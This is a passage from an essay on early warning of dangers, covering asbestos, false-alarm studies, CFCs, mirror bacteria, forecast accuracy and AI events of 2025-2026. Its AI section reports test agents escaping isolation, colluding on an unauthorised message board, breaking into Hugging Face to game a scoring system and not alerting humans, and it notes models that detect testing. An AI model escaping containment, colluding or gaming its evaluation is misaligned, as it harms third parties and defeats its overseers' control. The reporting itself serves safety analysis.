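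That delay gave manufacturers a hard argument to refute. Factories gradually reduced their dust, so whenever the harm from old conditions became clear, owners could say that current workers were breathing much less of it. Nobody could tell whether the lower levels were safe for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Liski and Salanié model the same problem, in which the absence of harm so far is poor evidence about whether recent exposure is safe. Healthy old workers added to the false reassurance, because people saw the survivors and not those who had died. When Gee visited asbestos factories in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to the pensioners who came to the annual party.

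Britain tightened its asbestos rules in the 1980s, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos factory for a few months. It banned all asbestos in 1999, and the European Union gave its members until 2005 to do the same. A remedy had existed long before the bans, as some American oil refineries were using mineral wool as insulation in the 1940s. After 1930, the main failure was in the third condition for early warning, because officials with the power to act did very little.

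The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, when most experts already accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims, or roughly 1,200 for each year of delay. The study also estimated that the earlier ban would have saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. These estimates deserve some caution because a campaigning organisation commissioned them, although the expected total of victims came from a Dutch ministry.

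### The search for false alarms

Before publishing its first volume, the agency asked industry representatives to suggest precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) then searched for such cases systematically in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner described the work again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the agency's 2013 volume.

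They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Many came from a few books critical of regulation, including one by Wildavsky. They confirmed a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk with a ban, label or other rule, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not real. For this evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, then on journal articles.

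| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The science is still undecided | 32 |
| People raised an alarm but no regulator acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

The real dangers include acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and global warming, all of which critics had called needless worries.

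One confirmed false alarm was about saccharin, an artificial sweetener. From 1977, American products containing it had to carry a cancer warning because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does so through a mechanism that does not seem to matter in humans. Another confirmed false alarm was about irradiating food to kill germs. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after studies found problems in animals. They became more willing to approve irradiation only in the 1980s, when reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin another harvest. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

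The fourth case, swine flu, was the most serious. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and in December officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and officials had received reports of 107 cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

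Ford's decision was easier to defend than its outcome suggests. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. Congress set aside $135 million for the vaccine. If a vaccine could prevent half the cost of a similar pandemic, that budget was justified on financial grounds alone as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above 7%. Many experts thought the chance was far higher. But one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign appeared, and his committee never properly discussed this. The official in charge thought that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill, and in 1957 only a quarter of the doses had reached people before the main outbreaks. That was a good reason to prepare the distribution along with the vaccine, but a weaker reason to start injections immediately.

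Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved holding back a product, which is the danger critics of precaution usually have in mind. The government's response to swine flu instead did harm by introducing a product quickly and on a huge scale.

### How much the count depends on judgement

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disagreed with the original version of this claim. He welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but thought that the analysis accepted risks as real too readily. In some cases it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. In others it treated a statistical association as a proven cause, or counted a substance as dangerous because nobody knew of a safe dose. Cox argued that a researcher using such criteria could find few false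 alarms even if there were many.

Hansen and Tickner later accepted that the sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might get different numbers. They stood by their main finding and said they had made their method transparent so that anyone could repeat it. Their reply doesn't answer Cox's objection that they applied a stricter standard to one side. Proving that something is harmless is very difficult, and Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

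The undecided cases matter most, because there are eight times as many of them as confirmed false alarms. Leave aside the 24 cases that Hansen and Tickner excluded for other reasons, and let *u* be the share of the 32 undecided cases that eventually prove false. The share of false alarms among the remaining 64 is then

(4 + 32*u*)/64

The share of false alarms is 6% if all the undecided dangers are real, 31% if half are, and 56% if none are. The evidence is consistent with any of these, so we can't safely conclude that false alarms are "few and far between".

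The cases that Hansen and Tickner exclude also matter. They leave out the false alarm over the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella because no regulator restricted the vaccine, which is reasonable in a study of regulation. But many British parents refused it after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism. Large studies found no link. South Wales had a large measles outbreak in 2012 and 2013, mostly among young people who had missed the vaccine.

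Excluding nuclear power is harder to justify. Critics say that fear of accidents stopped the United States from building reactors and left it burning more coal and gas. Hansen and Tickner answer that the country never officially banned reactors, that rising costs had already led companies to postpone many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that radioactive waste was a further concern. These points are all true, but coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have. If fear was even a small part of the reason reactors weren't built, this one case could outweigh dozens like saccharin.

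The list of 88 cases omits at least one clear false alarm. NASA quarantined the Apollo astronauts to guard against lunar microbes that did not exist, which seems to fit the definition well. The list includes only cases that someone complained about in print, and hardly anyone complained about the quarantine. The list therefore can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms.

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample, which Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes. It consisted of 31 public controversies about technology and health from between 1948 and 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed in 1977, before the outcomes of many were known. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could easily be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%. The figure is not directly comparable with Hansen and Tickner's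 because these were warnings in the news, and not all of them led to regulation. The two studies also classify some events differently. Resources calls a 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided.

Mazur also looked for signs people could have used at the time to judge which warnings to trust. The amount of news coverage did not help them. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. The source of a warning is a useful but rough guide, since Deane was a government official and Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides, was writing as a private citizen.

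Precaution can be justified even when false alarms are common. Suppose that ignoring a real danger does *M* harm on average and acting on a false alarm does *F*. With Mazur's figures, acting on every warning is better than ignoring every warning if 18*M* is greater than 13*F*, which means *M* must be more than about 0.72 times *F*. Even if all of Hansen and Tickner's undecided cases proved false, *M* would need to be only about 1.3 times *F*. Asbestos will kill hundreds of thousands of Europeans, while the warning on saccharin mostly cost manufacturers some sales. The argument for precaution against health hazards therefore depends less on the disputed count than on whether acting on some false alarms, perhaps including those about nuclear power, does as much harm as asbestos.

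### Genetic engineering: rules before any accident

Sometimes people act on a danger before it has hurt anyone. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make *recombinant DNA* by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg's laboratory planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974, he and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of experiment.

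About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary laboratory bench, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. They wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the next few years as evidence accumulated that the weakened bacteria were safe. In one test, researchers gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

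People could describe this danger in advance because it combined things they already understood. They knew what tumour viruses did and where *E. coli* lived, but not whether the combination would survive and spread. They could test that in a laboratory, so they learned about the danger before the technology was put to use. The rules were also easy to loosen, because the scientists who had asked for them wanted to get back to work.

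The fear seems to have been mostly unfounded, so critics could call Asilomar another false alarm that Hansen and Tickner's list omits. It did fairly little harm, delaying some researchers by a year or two. A more serious criticism is that the organisers kept biological weapons and the social effects of genetic engineering off the agenda to concentrate on laboratory safety. Asilomar dealt well with this direct effect of the technology but left the higher-order effects to others. At the time, the Soviet Union was starting a large secret programme to make weapons from engineered microbes.

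### CFCs: a correct warning that missed the worst of it

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the open Atlantic, and wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, asked where the chemicals eventually went. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions leave it unchanged. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer.

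Molina and Rowland could forecast ozone loss without any sign of damage because chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories and manufacturers knew roughly how many tonnes of CFCs they had sold. A known mechanism and a known quantity were also enough for Kessler's prediction about debris in orbit.

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, when the evidence was still largely theoretical. The switch was fairly easy because other propellants were available and cheap. Companies went on using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids, and world production began to rise again in the 1980s. In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over part of Antarctica was falling by more than a third each spring. They had expected a gradual loss of a few per cent, mostly at great heights, because their theory left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar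 winter. So even after scientists had identified the right chemical and the right harm, they badly misjudged how suddenly the harm would appear.

In 1987, before there was conclusive proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. From 1990 they strengthened the treaty into a complete phase-out, and scientists now expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in about 2066. All four conditions for early warning barely held. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the damage will have lasted for most of a century. If companies had started mass-producing CFCs a few decades earlier, the ozone hole would probably have opened before anybody had a theory to explain it or instruments to detect it.

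### Mirror life: a danger at least ten years away

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only left-handed amino acids to build its proteins and only right-handed sugars in its DNA. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some biologists hoped eventually to assemble a *mirror bacterium* from them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not react to a mirror bacterium until an infection was far advanced. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking it. It could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, and might spread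 through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells and changed their minds. The group thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, and asked funders not to support the work unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe.

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The main disagreement has been over where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make them much easier to produce, but building one would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Banning only the last step would preserve most of the benefits but leave less time to react if somebody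 ignored the ban.

Biologists could describe this danger because mirror-image molecules interact with each other exactly as the originals do, which let them work out a good deal about an organism that nobody had made. They can also test parts of the argument safely, such as how immune cells respond to mirror proteins. They can't easily test whether a mirror bacterium would thrive in the wild, so if everyone obeys the moratorium, nobody may ever find out whether the warning was a false alarm. Few companies or patients depend on mirror cells yet, so restraint is much easier than it was with asbestos.

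In all three cases, people predicted a physical or biological harm from a mechanism they could study, and did not have to predict how employers, voters or armies would respond to a new technology.

### How often forecasts of technology come true

The largest recent study of old predictions is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), by Mullins, who worked for a consulting firm. Mullins and colleagues took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 serious documents, such as United Nations reports, and could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event missed its predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

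About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. The rate was 37% for technology (47 out of 128) and 19% for the economy (17 out of 91). Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best, at 48%, while those from panels of experts succeeded only 16% of the time. Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did as well as those for ten, but the scoring rule allowed them larger errors. A 30-year forecast still counted as a success if it was nine years out, compared with three years for a ten-year forecast. The researchers could not check 43% of the forecasts that had seemed specific enough to score, so the real success rate could be quite different.

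Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in a 1967 book. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, probably because steady improvement in electronics gave forecasters a trend to follow. Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same book and found 12 successes.

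### The dispute over futurists

People who worry about the long-term effects of AI need to know whether thoughtful guesses about the distant future are worth anything. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, thinks they are. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, commissioned a small research firm, Arb, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb used only their non-fiction and also rated each prediction's difficulty. Among predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

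Luu's *Futurist predictions* reaches a much gloomier conclusion. Luu scored people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Others' predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Luu thinks most of the futurists applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and never examined their past mistakes. Forecasters with deep knowledge of a field did better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, was right about half the time. But Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, so they are weaker evidence.

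The two disagree partly because they scored different people, but scores also depend heavily on who does the judging. An admirer of Kurzweil claimed that 86% of the predictions in a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's forecasts were correct. Luu checked the same list and got 7%. A hit rate therefore means little without the predictions themselves. There is also no agreed standard for a good score. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect record, mainly because he bets against other people's rash predictions.

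Karnofsky argues that even a 50% success rate on difficult questions would be enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. This seems a good enough reason to prepare, since people insure against much less likely events. But a 50% success rate is a poor basis for a detailed rule, which may depend on five or six predictions at once. Five independent predictions, each with a 50% chance of being right, would all be right about 3% of the time.

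Recent forecasts about AI have instead underestimated its progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. In 2025 it scored the forecasts on questions that had been settled by then. Four of these questions concerned how well AI would do on tests such as mathematics problems and school and university exam questions. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. These forecasts looked only three years ahead. The institute also found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the settled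 questions and how much they feared an AI catastrophe, so the results do not show whose views on that risk are more reliable.

### Forecasting effects instead of machines

Nearly all of these studies cover forecasts that a machine would exist or that a number would reach some level. Mullins sorted forecasts by subject, such as energy or population, and did not separate forecasts about a technology from forecasts about its consequences. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is an exception. It compared predictions Americans made during those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves, and specialists in a field did no better than anyone else.

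That is only one study of one country and should be repeated, but its finding fits many individual cases. For example, Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would see each other on phone calls and read documents on the same screen. In the same article, he predicted that machines would do so much work that boredom would become a widespread disease, and that psychiatry would be the most important branch of medicine.

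Some effects are easier to foresee. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the forecasts in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, though "partly right" is a generous standard and Wells is remembered partly because he was right. One of his best forecasts was that cities would spread into huge built-up regions like the one now stretching from Boston to Washington. Wells assumed that people would keep travelling up to about an hour to work. At walking pace, that limits a city to a radius of about four miles. With trains at 30 miles an hour, the radius could be 30 miles and the area more than fifty times as large. Wells could predict this higher-order effect because trains changed one limit, speed, while the time people were willing to travel stayed about the same.

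## Advanced AI: the warning signs of 2025 and 2026 and the response

The forecasters who underestimated AI in 2022 were guessing about systems nobody had built. By 2026, testers could measure what such systems do, and hundreds of AI agents had broken into another company's computers. Recent events in computer security provide a partial test of the four conditions for early warning: a timely sign, recognition, action and a working remedy.

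In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, as Bengio and colleagues report. No such attack had happened, so the safeguards were a precaution, and nobody can say whether they prevented an attack or responded to a false alarm. Evidence about hacking is easier to check, since testers can let a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in.

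### The pace of AI and the pace of rules

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

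A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year and 32-fold in 18 months. If a law took effect 18 months after it passed, models' time horizon would have grown in the meantime from 27 hours to about five months of full-time work. The trend may slow down before then.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons themselves are less certain. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, though that is only about four months of progress at the present pace. The doubling time might also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not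 test.

A more serious objection is that tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's performance at real work would be about 18 months behind the chart. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict.

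This is a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about hacking. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a break-in also has a checkable result, because the attacker can see whether it worked and try again if it didn't.

### A test that took five months to build

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that the models try to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also beat a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier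 model had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these ranges. Dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

A long attack can go from nearly impossible to routine quite suddenly. If all 32 steps have to succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it about 72% of the time. On this assumption, the improvement from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 required the success rate per step to rise only from about 96% to 98%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so these figures are only a guide, but they help explain what happened next.

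AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, which a model with a true success rate below 78% would do less than one time in twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

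Zero Energy was still easier than a real target in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Alert security staff might well notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. The result shows what these models can do to a well-built network that nobody is watching, which is still worrying because many organisations have no one on watch at night.

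Some tests give earlier warning than others. Before the AISI results came out, the security company Irregular ran GPT-6 Astra on 226 separate hacking challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate challenges can reveal partial progress, whereas a test that requires a model to complete a long attack may reveal none until the model can do nearly all of it.

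The first signs came in time, since AISI reported the April result before any known disaster caused by an AI hacker. But tests are becoming obsolete faster. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows about 2.6-fold in the five months AISI needed to build Zero Energy. By July, models were already outgrowing the tests of their hacking skill, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* a few weeks before an American deadline for new testing standards. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it used to be of how they will behave in use.

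### The break-in at Hugging Face

By late June 2026, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, had warned that AI could bypass existing cyber defences within months, as CBS News reported in *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. An attack followed in July, and it came from inside an AI company.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in a closed environment without internet access. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face using a method nobody had seen before. OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in for several days, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

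Two METR researchers and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI finding out what the agents had done. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked more to learn how OpenAI scored the test than to steal the answers.

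InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents worked together to pursue goals none of them could have achieved alone. Testing a single agent would therefore have revealed little about this danger. The Argus explosions misled American scientists in much the same way.

The investigators had much better records than most accident investigators because these agents write out their reasoning. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains METR's data, counts at least twenty agents that asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. It quotes three that considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried. Aviation became safer partly because pilots reported their own near misses, and AI developers cannot yet rely on agents to do the same.

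### Agreement that it was a warning, but not about what

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (ABC13 Houston, *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own*, 2026). METR published its investigation five weeks later. That is quick by historical standards; Frank Lahm took five months to report on the first fatal aeroplane crash.

In August, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). Yudkowsky and Soares had expected AI companies to explain such events away, but OpenAI did somewhat better. Its technical report promised improvements to training, supervision and incident response. But the blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI showed little self-reflection about its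 decisions, safety culture or approach to making models behave well.

Technology companies and safety advocates drew opposite lessons from the event. Three days after the announcement, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter urging the American government not to ban open-weight models, and Nvidia soon led dozens of companies into an alliance to develop open AI tools for cyber defence. Safety advocates worried that open models would make such attacks easier, because users can sometimes remove the models' guardrails. Perrigo reports a common estimate that open models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills might become available for anyone to download between February and May 2027.

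Outsiders can also miss a warning sign because they are not allowed to see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. It gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but it makes early warning harder, because the best evidence that AI research is accelerating may also help rivals speed up their own. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot examine, and METR thought much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

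What METR could publish changed some minds. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast) and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Within days, members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought their forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. Before the update, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

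Few governments have a regular way to learn about such things. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how prepared 24 countries were at the end of August. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### What governments did

Before the break-in, the American government had issued the June executive order and imposed the sudden restrictions that Ball criticised. California sued OpenAI afterwards, on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If California wins, other developers will have the incentive that Gans described to consider harms in advance, and will find it harder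 to argue that they could not have foreseen an accident. But lawsuits are slow, and this one had barely begun by December.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

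A rule requiring approval before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents attacked during internal testing. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed something during the days when its staff did not, and liability would have given the company more reason to build a stronger enclosure. Of these ideas, the SAFE AI Act therefore fits the event best, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which means about July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027.

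After a summit between the United States and China in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. In its account, China referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but this is not in any written statement from the talks.

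The incident channel is the most practical of these results, because an attack by AI agents in one country on computers in the other could be mistaken for a deliberate act of war. The obvious precedent is the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they set up only after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to disaster. Nobody yet knows whether the new channel will work, or whether either government will use it when an incident is embarrassing.

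### What companies did

OpenAI's rules class a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level. It treated that doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards, much as Price would recommend for an extreme danger. AISI's results later supported the "Critical" rating.

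The safeguards helped, but they leave gaps. In tests where attackers try to trick a model into helping with forbidden hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance, would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour, so the true risk may be quite different. The calculation mainly shows why a high refusal rate is not enough without monitoring. OpenAI also reports that, in simulations, Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and doing only what users had authorised, the kind of behaviour that failed in July.

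On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was a precaution. Few companies in any industry have held back their main product without an accident or a regulator's order.

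In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues in the meantime. The estimate leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If its staff close a security hole in that time that would have let somebody steal the model, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time.

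### PHP: a repair that came first

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws by searching the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

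By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). All four conditions for early warning appear to have held. The researchers found the danger before any known mass attack, PHP's developers understood it, and they wrote a fix that worked.

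This was easier to handle than most of the dangers people fear from AI, partly because a single group of developers could write one repair for everybody. Website owners wanted to install it because their own sites were at risk, whereas a satellite operator who removes a dead satellite mostly protects other people. Closing a website for a few days also does little harm and is easy to reverse. Even so, the margin was small, because the attacks on the decoy servers show that somebody had a working method within five days.

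That margin will probably shrink. On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is good advice for organisations that can follow it, but a hospital that has to check every software change to its medical equipment before installing it may not be able to act that quickly.

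### Whether the response was large enough

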